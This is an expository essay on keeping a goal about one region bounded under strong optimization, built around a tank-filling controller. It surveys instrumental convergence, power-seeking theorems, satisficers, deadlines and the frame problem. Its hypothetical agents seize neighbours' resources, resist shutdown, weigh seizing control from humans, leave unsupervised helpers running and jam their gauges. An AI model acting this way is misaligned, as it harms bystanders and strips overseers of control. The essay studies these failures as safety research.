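# Keeping a goal about a bounded region bounded under strong optimization

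## What a bounded goal is and how its pursuit can spill over

A bounded goal is a goal about one limited part of the world for a limited time, such as keeping this room at 23 °C overnight, sorting this file or filling that tank by noon. People give such goals to thermostats, contractors and programs every day, usually without causing distant changes that anyone minds. This is largely because whatever pursues the goal has limited abilities. A thermostat, for example, can only switch a boiler on or off. It is less clear that distant effects will stay this minor when the same goal goes to an *optimizer*, meaning any system that searches over possible courses of action and picks those that score best. Logicians, programmers and AI safety researchers have all worked on versions of the question of whether someone can write the goal so that even a strong optimizer leaves the rest of the world alone,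 except where somebody asked for a change.

### States, plans and scores

A *variable* is a property of the world that can take different values, such as the litres in a tank or whether a lamp is on. A *state* gives a value to every variable at one moment, so it covers the tank, the street outside and the weather. It also covers the controller, the machine doing the work. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) likewise defines the environment as a set of objects that contains the agent itself. A controller might therefore change its own wiring and sensors.

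A *plan* is a list of actions fixed in advance. A *policy* is a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action, so it can react to surprises. For most purposes, one can think of a policy as a plan with "if" clauses. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), the policy also takes the goal as an input.

To compare plans, an optimizer needs numbers. A *reward* or *utility* function assigns a number to each state, or to each whole history of states. A plan rarely leads to one certain history, though. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) pictures a single state branching into many possible futures, with the agent picking the action whose futures have the highest utility once each is weighted by its probability. This weighted sum is the *expected score*:

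$$E[u \mid \pi] = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid \pi)\, u(\omega)$$

where π is the plan, ω runs over the histories it might produce, and u is the score. If the score can only be 1 or 0, the expected score is just the probability of success.

### The workshop tank

Suppose a controller scores 1 if a workshop tank holds between 99 and 101 litres at noon, and 0 otherwise.

The *region* is the set of variables, over a stated stretch of time, that a goal is about. In this case it is one volume at one instant. The *criterion* is the rule that scores an outcome based only on the region. A goal with such a criterion is a *bounded goal*. In symbols, if $\omega_R$ is the part of a history that lies in the region, the score is $f(\omega_R)$ for some function f, so two histories with the same volume at noon get the same score however else they differ. The neighbours' house is outside the region, and so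 is the tank itself at one minute past twelve.

The controller has found two plans. Plan A opens the inlet and fills the tank in the normal way. It succeeds with probability 0.99, because occasionally a pump fails or the mains pressure drops. Plan B does the same but also seizes the neighbours' water and power as a reserve, which raises the probability to 0.9999. Each plan's expected score equals its probability of success, so B wins by 0.0099, or about one extra success in a hundred noons. The criterion gives no weight to anything outside the region, including the neighbours' loss of water, so the controller would choose B even for a much smaller gain.

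Whether the controller ends up with Plan B depends on how strong it is. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer's strength as a number k, its optimizing power. The optimizer starts with an initial probability distribution over outcomes and changes it according to k. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on outcomes with scores near the best attainable. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each outcome's initial probability by $e^{k \times \text{score}}$ and then rescales so that the total is 1.

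Apply that formula to the two plans instead of to outcomes, and suppose Plan B starts out a thousand times less likely than Plan A, since it is an odd thing to think of. The odds of B against A are then

$$\frac{1}{1000}\, e^{0.0099\,k}$$

B gets about 0.3% of the probability at k = 100 and about 95% at k = 1,000, even though the criterion and the gap of 0.0099 are the same in both cases. A gap that small has little effect on what a weak optimizer chooses, which is why a badly written criterion can look fine for a long time.

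An optimizer's strength also depends on other factors. *General agents contain world models* rates an agent by how far its chance of success may fall short of the best possible agent's, and by the depth of the goals for which that limit holds. Depth is roughly the number of sub-goals a goal strings together, so seizing a neighbour's power supply is a deeper goal than opening a valve. An optimizer must also be able to carry out the plans it finds, so a controller wired to a single valve cannot execute Plan B however well it searches.

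### Three things that "bounded" can mean

When someone calls the tank goal bounded, they may be making any of these claims:

- The criterion reads only the region.
- The effects of pursuing the goal stay in the region.
- The resources used come from the region.

Anyone can check the claim about reading by looking at the rule, and for the tank it is true by construction. The claims about effects and resources depend on how a particular system pursues the goal in a particular world, so the wording of the rule isn't enough to check them. Plan B makes both false. A Plan C might leave the inlet running and let an overflow pipe hold the level at 100 litres. It could use only the workshop's own metered supply, as the claim about resources requires, and still put water in the neighbours' cellar.

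Taken literally, the claims about effects and resources are false of Plan A too. The region is one volume at noon, so all the water and electricity come from outside it, and the pump warms the room a little. No plan that does anything could pass. The useful versions must therefore require only that outside changes and outside resources stay within what somebody has allowed, such as the metered supply. Someone has to write that allowance down, because the criterion does not contain it.

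*Task (AI goal)*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, defines a stricter kind of bounded goal. A Task is a goal that an agent can meet as fully as possible while working on only a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The tank criterion lacks the limit on effort. Arbital's example is the enchanted broomstick from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which is ordered to fill a cauldron by one o'clock and floods the workshop, even though the goal looks local in space and time.

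Outside effects and outside resources overlap, since taking the neighbours' water is also a change to the neighbours. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives a way to distinguish them. The doctrine is an old ethical principle that treats harm as a means differently from harm as a by-product, and the paper turns this distinction into a formal test. An effect is a means if the agent could not achieve its goal without the things involved in the effect, and a side effect otherwise. In Plan C, the tank would still fill if the neighbours' cellar weren't there, so the flooding is a side effect. The extra 0.0099 in Plan B would be lost without the neighbours' water and power, so seizing them is a means to that extra certainty.

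The difference affects how each can be prevented. An optimizer may lose no score by avoiding a side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, describes an objective about moving a box that doesn't mention a nearby vase. If another route is just as good, the optimizer can spare the vase without losing score, but the objective gives it no reason to take that route. When the effect is a means to the goal, the optimizer loses score by avoiding it. A rule that only breaks ties in favour of leaving things alone would therefore save the vase but wouldn't protect the neighbours.

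### Why ignoring a region does not protect it

An optimizer may disturb neighbouring regions even if it has no interest in them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model for checking this. The model's world consists of separate regions, and the agent acts in each one. The regions affect each other only through a shared pool of resources. Actions in one region can add to the pool, and a fuller pool makes more actions possible in other regions. The total score is the sum of the regions' scores. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's score is the same in every state the region could be in.

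The main result is that every optimal strategy harvests the ignored region if harvesting recovers the resources it uses, as solar panels do, and the resources gained allow a higher score than the agent could reach without them. Giving the region a little weight in the goal doesn't help much. If the state of the region can shift the total score by at most Δ, the agent still harvests whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds Δ. The model leaves out chance, so it applies only loosely to the tank, but there a controller that counted the neighbours' entire condition as worth 0.005 would still choose Plan B.

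Their toy example shows how far the spillover can go. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It scores points for 1s in every region except one. As long as the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all of the ignored region or all but one of its cells. If two unburnt cells were left there and a 0 remained in another region, the agent could score more by burning one of the two and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1.

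So even in a world with perfect walls between regions, a criterion that depends only on one region does not confine the agent's resource use to that region. But the model makes strong assumptions. The agent finds the true optimum, which no real system does, and it stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model cannot predict which strategies a limited algorithm would find.

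The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, a state has L attributes that people care about, but the score depends on only J of them. A constraint forces trade-offs, so that more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. If the score always rises with the attributes it depends on, and the optimization converges to a final state, then every unscored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an unscored attribute slightly, use the slack to raise a scored one, and get a higher score.

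This does not cover the tank if the attribute is litres, because more is not always better, and 102 litres scores 0. It fits better if the attribute is the *probability* of having the right volume at noon, since the expected score always rises with that probability. But then taking each additional litre of the neighbours' water would have to raise the probability slightly, which is much easier to believe of the first thousand litres than of the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that the final state need not be bad, since that depends on how much people mind the loss. In their example of a content recommender that optimizes for advertising revenue and engagement quality while ignoring diversity and community well-being, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the optimization continues.

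A more basic objection comes from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which distinguishes the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue them. People often conflate the two. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A controller with other values might likewise stop at the neighbours' fence. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicts Plan B from the criterion alone. But the restraint then comes from those other values, not from the tank goal, so anyone judging whether the goal is safe to hand over would have to judge the values as well.

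### Measuring how far a goal reaches

*Locality of goals* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi, proposes a way to measure how bounded a goal is, based on how far from a system one must look to check whether its goal has been met. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "Maintain the temperature of the room at 23 °C" is less local, and "no death from cancer in the whole world" is far less so. More precisely, given a model of the world that includes the system, a goal's locality is inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest ball centred on the system that contains enough information to evaluate the goal.

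If the model includes time, the ball extends into the past and future as well. Shimi uses this to distinguish short-sighted goals from short-term ones. The goal "Always have an ice cream within four hours of now, either way" is long-term because it never ends, but it is short-sighted because checking it at any given moment only requires looking four hours into the past and future.

A goal can be too local. A goal about a sensor's reading gives the system a reason to tamper with the sensor, which the field calls *wireheading*. For example, if the controller's criterion is "the gauge shows 100" instead of "the tank holds 100", jamming the gauge satisfies it. Goals far out in the world give a system reasons to gather resources and to harm whatever the goal leaves out. The tank goal lies between these extremes. It is local enough to look harmless, but Plan B can still help achieve it.

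Shimi called the proposal a first exploration, far from a formalization, and a long comment under the post points out a problem with regions that can move. The goal "Keep this room above 23 degrees" stops being local if someone carries the room across a continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a different galaxy. The worst-case distance has no limit for nearly any goal about the environment, so the commenter expected the scale to reduce to two values, near 0 for goals about the outside world and near 1 for goals about the system's own inputs, outputs and internals. The tank example is ambiguous in the same way. A criterion about this particular tank covers a wider area once somebody loads the tank onto a lorry, while a criterion about a spot on the workshop floor can be met with a different tank.

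Measuring locality by distance also fails to reflect size, so a goal about a single vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same locality as a goal about the whole galaxy. The commenter suggested covering the relevant information with several small balls and adding up their radii. Another reader suggested drawing the border by what information gets out (a Markov blanket) instead of by distance. Defining the region as a set of variables avoids this problem, because the tank's volume is one variable wherever the tank is.

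A person and the system may have to look different distances to check whether the goal was met. The person might confirm success by reading a memory cell 30 centimetres from the system, while the system has to read another 200 miles away. The commenter thought only the system's distance mattered for safety, because that is the distance over which it may act.

The objection about certainty is harder to answer. The commenter argued that nobody can be *certain* of having eaten an ice cream, since a clever enough illusion could have fooled them, and searching the entire reachable future would not rule it out. The measure therefore needs a probability p, and becomes how far one must look to know with probability above p that the goal has been met. For the tank, a glance at the gauge may be enough for p = 0.99. At p = 0.9999, the gauge's calibration, its wiring and who last had access to it start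 to matter. The criterion still depends only on a single volume at noon, but a higher p makes more of the world relevant to checking it, and that region has no definite edge until someone chooses p.

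## Writing the criterion: limits on place, time and certainty

Anyone writing a bounded goal must decide how much to ask for, by when, and how sure the optimizer must be before it stops. In practice, some of these limits keep the goal modest much more effectively than others, and specifying a fixed amount helps surprisingly little.

### Asking for a fixed amount

The goal "make as many paperclips as possible" has no end. As Arbital points out, more effort would always be preferable, up to the most the system can exert. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that naming a number doesn't solve the problem. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to verify that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then keep repeating the tests. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*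 (2014) repeats the argument for exactly one million paperclips. The agent can never quite rule out that it hallucinated them or has false memories, so continuing may always have a higher expected score than halting. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", in which the agent turns most available resources into infrastructure for its goal, to people's detriment.

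The derivation is short. With a score of 1 or 0, the expected score is again the probability of success. Suppose this probability is p if the agent stops now, and p + ε if it first does some further thing a. Then

$$E[u \mid a] - E[u \mid \text{stop}] = (p + \varepsilon) - p = \varepsilon$$

This difference doesn't include the effects of action a on the rest of the world, because the criterion depends only on the region. So a scores higher than stopping whenever ε is above zero, whether a is a second look at the gauge or the conversion of a continent into testing laboratories. The argument assumes that some action can always raise p further and that the score includes no penalty for doing more.

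How long an agent keeps checking its work can depend on whether checking carries a penalty. Suppose a finished batch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each recount finds and fixes 90% of whatever error remains. The nth recount then raises the chance of success by 0.9 × 10^−(n+2). All the recounts after the first can add no more than 0.0001 in total, but the agent carries on because it gains nothing by stopping. If success is worth one point and each recount subtracts a millionth of a point, the agent stops after the third, because the fourth would add less than the penalty takes away.

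So any fixed penalty per check, however small, eventually ends the checking. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since the agent keeps testing only if there is no relevant cost. But an ordinary cost, such as the electricity bill, doesn't matter to an agent whose criterion counts only paperclips unless somebody puts it into the score. Commenters under *Superintelligence 12* suggested capping the energy or computing steps the agent may use, and one of them pointed out that the cap would "somehow" have to include all activity under the agent's control, which presumably covers machines it starts elsewhere and people it persuades to help. A penalty for outside change could also go into the score, but it has difficulties of its own.

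In the derivation, any increase in probability, however small, is also a reason to act. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. This question is settled by construction for a system that maximizes an expected score, but not for one that merely tends to bring something about.

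A limit on place has much the same weakness as a limit on quantity. Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space and concludes that it still has reason to harvest resources from everywhere else. It could use them to build computers that work out better uses of the matter inside the volume, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about ignored regions supports a similar conclusion, but Bostrom also explains how an agent could use the extra resources when the region it cares about is tiny. Each addition would bring much less benefit than the last, but Bostrom expects expansion to continue because mature technology also makes further resources easier to obtain. The argument is weaker for agents without such technology, which may not find the effort worthwhile, and for agents with rivals of similar strength.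 A workshop controller today is in that position, but this again depends on the controller and its surroundings, not on its goal.

### Deadlines and speed

A deadline removes the premise that some further action can always raise p. At one minute past twelve, the controller can no longer change the volume the workshop tank held at noon. ε is then exactly zero for every action, so further checking has no value.

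Short-term goals also make many preparations pointless. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, says that a player who mostly cares about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only aim is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own intelligence or hoarding resources would only slow it down.

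This is right about the time before the milk arrives, but "as soon as possible" has no deadline. After delivering the milk, the agent can still be uncertain whether it really did, or whether the carton holds a full quart. If it discovers a mistake, it can go back to the shop, because late milk scores better than no milk. So the over-verification problem returns after the delivery. "Deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" avoids this because late success counts for nothing, so after ten minutes the agent has either succeeded or failed.

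A score that only shrinks with time therefore cannot replace a deadline. If success is worth $e^{-t}$ after t hours, its value after a day is tiny but still positive, so an optimizer has reason to keep pursuing it unless something else in the score counts against doing so. Bostrom makes a related point about agents that discount the future at a steady rate. Discounting shrinks the present value of the resources a distant probe would gather, but it shrinks the present value of the resources used to send the probe by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger.

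Rewarding speed also brings back a quantity to maximize. In a discussion under a post on limited agents, one commenter remarked that people usually want satisfaction rapidly, and another that an agent built this way maximizes the inverse of the time taken. Such an agent always gains by saving another second, so the courier with the milk has a reason to run red lights or, if it is powerful enough, to clear the road.

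If late success is worthless and early success earns no bonus, the goal is about as limited in time as a criterion can make it, but several things remain open.

A noon deadline doesn't limit what the controller does at half past eleven. It rules out only projects that would take too long to help, such as building a factory to make better pumps. The deadline gives less protection against a stronger optimizer, which might seize the neighbours' water in four minutes when a weak one would need a month. If the tank is full at eleven, the controller also has a spare hour in which extra checks and guards still raise p. A tighter deadline would leave less spare time, but it would also make the ordinary plan less reliable and outside help more useful. If the criterion depends on a clock's reading rather than the actual time, the controller can gain extra minutes by slowing the clock.

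Nothing that happens after noon affects the score, so the controller gains nothing by reconnecting the neighbours' water. A plan that leaves something running is more worrying. A commenter under the same post observed that a simple way to meet a limited goal is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit. The helper may then continue unsupervised after the goal has been met. For example, the controller could write a small program that keeps the tank at 100 litres and leave it running past the noon deadline, because adding an end date would take effort and wouldn't raise the score.

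### Quotas that recur

A yearly quota, such as exactly ten million paperclips every year, seems to combine a fixed amount with a series of deadlines. It arguably restrains the agent further, because the agent has to meet the quota again next year. Taking over the earth to recount this year's paperclips might provoke human resistance or an unforeseen geological disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. Both may be unlikely, but after thousands of recounts, each is surely more likely than a remaining miscount.

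This seems a sound reply to over-verification. The agent compares one tiny probability with others that are less tiny, and would rather avoid the larger risk. However, having a stake in next year also gives the agent a reason to *secure* next year, and people who might interfere are one of the main threats to it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will shut the agent down for good, and that seizing control would cut this to 0.1%. An attempt to seize control succeeds with probability s, and failure means immediate shutdown. If the agent's goal covers only one year, it meets the goal with probability 0.99 if it leaves things alone and 0.999s if it makes the attempt, so it tries only if s is above about 0.991. If the goal sets a quota for every year to come, the expected number of years in which it meets the quota is 99 if it leaves things alone and 999s if it makes the attempt,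 so it tries whenever s is above about 0.1.

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. A recurring quota gives the agent less incentive to recount the current batch but more incentive to control the future, which is the greater concern. Someone who needs ten million paperclips a year would do better to issue a one-year goal each January, provided the agent has no stake in whether it gets another.

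### "Probable enough"

The remaining setting is certainty. Unlike a maximizer, which looks for the best option, a *satisficer* looks for one that is good enough. The goal could require a 99% chance of a full tank instead of the highest possible chance. Plan A, the ordinary way of filling the tank, meets this requirement, so the controller would have no reason to prefer seizing the neighbours' supply.

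Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this is less safe than it looks. The example there is an agent that values each paperclip equally and aims for an expected nine. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so in general

$$E[U \mid \text{some agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U]$$

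A satisficer can hit its target by turning itself into a maximizer, unless others punish maximizers for being maximizers. If the direct plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is easier.

The commenter BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show. If a coin lands one way, she gets eight paperclips. If it lands the other way, the host offers her nine and, if she refuses, ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected total is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected total of 9. So Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the coin lands.

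Other readers objected that Sally needn't rewrite anything if she can commit to a whole strategy in advance. They are right, but that strategy is the maximizer's, so her behaviour in the game is no more modest. A better objection is that many satisficers already have a plan that reaches the target, so they have no incentive to change. Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, and Sally's case shows that it is sometimes necessary. Neither supports the title's claim that satisficers in general want to become maximizers.

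Whoever sets the threshold in a goal has to know in advance how well ordinary plans do, because the threshold protects the neighbours only if an ordinary plan meets it. Plan A just passes at 0.99. At 0.995 it fails, leaving the controller only Plan B.

Even a well-placed threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the controller chooses. Plan B also passes at 0.99, and the controller has no reason to prefer or avoid it, so the choice depends on the search order or the tie-breaking rule. One commenter concluded that a satisficing agent isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses between two ways of meeting its goal.

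The threshold is also ambiguous. If x is the number of paperclips, an agent might cap the expectation, min(E[x], 9), or take the expectation of a capped number, E[min(x, 9)]. Under the first rule, a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips is satisfactory, since its expected value is ten. Under the second, it is worth almost nothing. The second rule handles this case better, but an agent that maximizes E[min(x, 9)] is still a maximizer, so it has the full incentive to check and recheck that the nine paperclips exist. So does an agent that maximizes a score of 1 for at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise. To avoid this over-verification, the threshold has to be a rule for when to stop searching, not part of the score the agent maximizes.

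Two attempts to patch the idea fail. The first requires the agent to *stay* above the threshold from now on. Armstrong replied that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because its expected score can never fall without new information. The second adds an upper limit, as a commenter under *Superintelligence 12* did in suggesting a band of 89 to 95% certainty. This rules out Plan B at 0.9999. But the controller could carry out Plan B, then use a random number to spoil the tank deliberately in 6% of cases. That brings the probability down to about 0.94, inside the band, and the neighbours still have no water. A later project, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, studies algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal to a given target. The question of which route the agent takes to the target applies to these algorithms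 too.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

All these arguments consider one goal at a time. Several researchers have instead proved theorems about how many goals in a large class make it rational to gain control or resources. If most do, someone writing a small goal will want to know whether theirs is one of them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses *Markov decision processes*. The world has finitely many states, the agent sees which one it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Each reward depends on a single state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state, and at γ = 1 it considers only its long-run average reward. The agent is *optimal*, meaning it always finds the best policy.

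They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power ½, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state for good or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has power ⅔, the average of the better of two draws.

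Here "most" is defined by taking any reward function and counting the ways to shuffle its numbers among the states. When one branch of a fork contains a copy of everything the other branch offers, plus more, swapping the matching states pairs each shuffle that favours the small branch with one that favours the large branch. At least as many shuffles therefore favour the large branch. For agents that maximize average reward, this means that most shuffles make it optimal to avoid any single dead end when the agent could settle elsewhere. Since models often represent shutdown as a dead end, Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, too, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

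The result about shutdown concerns an agent that averages reward over an unlimited future. A short goal, such as a reward that arrives once, at noon, adds nothing to that average, so every policy ties, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that at a discount rate of γ = 0, both branches of their example are equally likely to be best if the rewards are independent draws from one distribution. Another of their results, about keeping options open, holds at every discount rate but requires symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy.

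Narrow goals can also escape the theorem because it only covers most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Suppose a world has four on-off variables, one of which records whether the tank is right. It has 16 states, and a goal about the tank alone gives reward 1 to the eight in which the tank is right. There are 12,870 ways to shuffle eight 1s among 16 states, and only two depend on the tank alone, one rewarding a right tank and the other a wrong one. A claim about most of the 12,870 can easily be false of both. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles are likelier than others because people try to specify good reward functions, but they add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward bad power-seeking. Their theorem therefore gives little evidence about whether the tank goal is safe.

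*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the power-seeking results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes. A satisficer with a fixed rule for breaking ties can be one of these, so replacing a maximizer with a satisficer doesn't by itself avoid the theorems.

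Gallow also considers goals in bulk but draws them differently. The agent's desires assign a number to each complete way the world might be. Every such world has the same expected value, the values are as likely to lie above the average as below it, and learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is exactly as likely to favour either. With three or more acts, and normally distributed values, it is somewhat likelier to choose an act that leaves less to chance. If $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world W given act A, the relevant measure is

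$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

which is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. This resembles the pressure towards certainty in over-verification, but it concerns how predictable the *whole world* is. A plan could make the noon volume almost certain and leave everything else in chaos.

An analysis of one-off choices leaves out the main use of resources, which is to improve later choices. For sequences of choices, Gallow finds two more tendencies, to keep one's present desires and to favour acts that allow more choices later. Neither amounts to a drive to survive. For example, Gallow's agent will often play Russian roulette if each round it survives brings another choice and the safe option ends the game. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, denying that instrumental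 rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the idea that a superintelligent machine would by default cause a catastrophe. This conclusion should not reassure us about the tank, because it assumes that the scores of different worlds are independent. Under the tank criterion, learning one world's score reveals the score of every other world with the same noon volume, and the independence assumption fails for every other bounded goal too. Gallow also lets the agent care about its own choices, so it might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize anything. A criterion that depends only on the tank contains no such preference. In reply to critics, Gallow said that the place to object was the probability distribution over desires, and asked them for a better one. Nobody in this debate has supplied one for goals that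 people write on purpose.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes less about the goal. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. Its power at any point is the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's utilities are random, and no outcome is favoured in advance. No range of utility functions is ruled out, except that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one branch offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses that branch with probability 1, and will accept some small risk to reach it.

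Most real choices are trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle them all. Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent must choose between two branches. The first lets it rule out any single outcome, with equal chances for the other nine. The second lets it triple the chance of any single outcome, to 3 in 12 against 1 in 12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome is certain to be satisfied on the first branch and has about a 0.92 chance on the second. If the agent wants just one outcome, its chances are about 0.11 and 0.25. Which branch counts as more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goal.

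Tarsney's framework suits bounded goals better than the others because its outcomes can be defined as the possible volumes at noon. Power is then worth having only if it affects that volume. Control over the neighbours' water is useful only to the extent that it makes 100 litres more certain, and control over the rest of the street is useless. Survival matters only until noon, because after that the lottery over volumes is the same whether or not the agent exists.

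Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, would still tempt most agents, Tarsney argues, unless their prospects without it are already very good or the costs of seeking it are high. This is the condition that a goal's author can do most about. Let $p_0$ be the chance of success by ordinary means, and suppose a bid for power fails with probability q and that failure ruins the goal. The bid succeeds at best with probability 1 − q, so it is worthwhile only if

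$$q < 1 - p_0$$

For the tank, $p_0$ is 0.99, so the controller should leave the neighbours alone unless its bid is more than 99% likely to work. For a goal that ordinary means achieve only 40% of the time, it should accept up to a 60% risk of failure. Goals that are easy to satisfy are therefore safer, even though their criteria are no better at protecting the neighbours. But the protection shrinks as the optimizer gets stronger and q falls, and it covers only bids whose failure would spoil the tank. A controller that can fill the tank first, then try for the neighbours' supply as a reserve, may lose nothing by trying.

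## Saying that everything else stays the same: the frame problem

A criterion that depends only on the tank does little to protect the neighbours. The obvious repair is to add that everything else must stay as it is, but "everything else" is hard to write down. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, ran into this difficulty in 1969. They wanted a program to work out from written statements whether a plan would succeed, not to forbid anything, and they found they had to tell it all the things each action would *not* do. The *frame problem* is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged thing.

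### Counting what doesn't happen

Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, recounts McCarthy and Hayes's example of a phone call. They wrote down plausible conditions and effects for looking up a number and dialling it, but they couldn't prove that doing one and then the other would work, because nothing they had written ruled out the caller's telephone disappearing while the caller was reading the phone book.

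The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. Logicians call a variable that can change over time, such as an object's colour or position, a *fluent*. Suppose a program has two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A starts out red and in the house. The program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would say that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules, because they leave open whether moving an object changes its colour. The program needs two more statements, called *frame axioms*: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting an object doesn't change its position.

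Two extra statements are easy to write, but a world with M actions and N fluents needs almost M × N of them, because most actions leave most fluents unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, there are 100,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes five fluents, 500 of those pairs are real effects, and each of the other 99,500 needs a statement that the action leaves the fluent unchanged.

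Many of those statements would also sometimes be false. For example, moving an object changes its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. Schubert points out that when other people are around, nothing guarantees that the person you want to call will stay at home while you look up the number.

### Assuming that things persist

It would be much shorter to say once that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is the *common sense law of inertia*. Classical logic cannot express it, because in classical logic adding a statement never removes a conclusion. The program should conclude that the object kept its colour, but withdraw that conclusion when information about the paint is added. Logics that allow this are *nonmonotonic*, and researchers built several of them with the frame problem in mind.

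Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, tells what happened next. In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed a default rule: if something has a property before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still has the property afterwards, conclude that it does. If Alice is in a room when Bob walks in, Alice is still there afterwards. Reiter didn't try the rule out on any particular domain. A few years later McCarthy suggested a different way to get the same result, in which facts persist unless something about the event is "abnormal" for them:

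$$T(f,s) \wedge \neg AB(f,e,s) \;\rightarrow\; T(f, \text{Result}(e,s))$$

In words, if fact f is true in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to event e in s, then f is still true after e. The program assumes no more abnormality than it has to. A possible story of events is *minimal* if removing any of its abnormalities would contradict the other statements, and the program accepts only what is true in every minimal story.

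*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives a small example in which this fails. A person is alive at the start, and somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots. Under one rule, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and this counts as abnormal with respect to staying alive. No rule gives waiting any effect. In the intended story, the gun stays loaded and the person dies, which takes one abnormality. In another story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. This also takes one abnormality, but a different one, so neither story's set of abnormalities contains the other's, and both stories are minimal. The program therefore can't conclude whether the person is alive or dead at the end.

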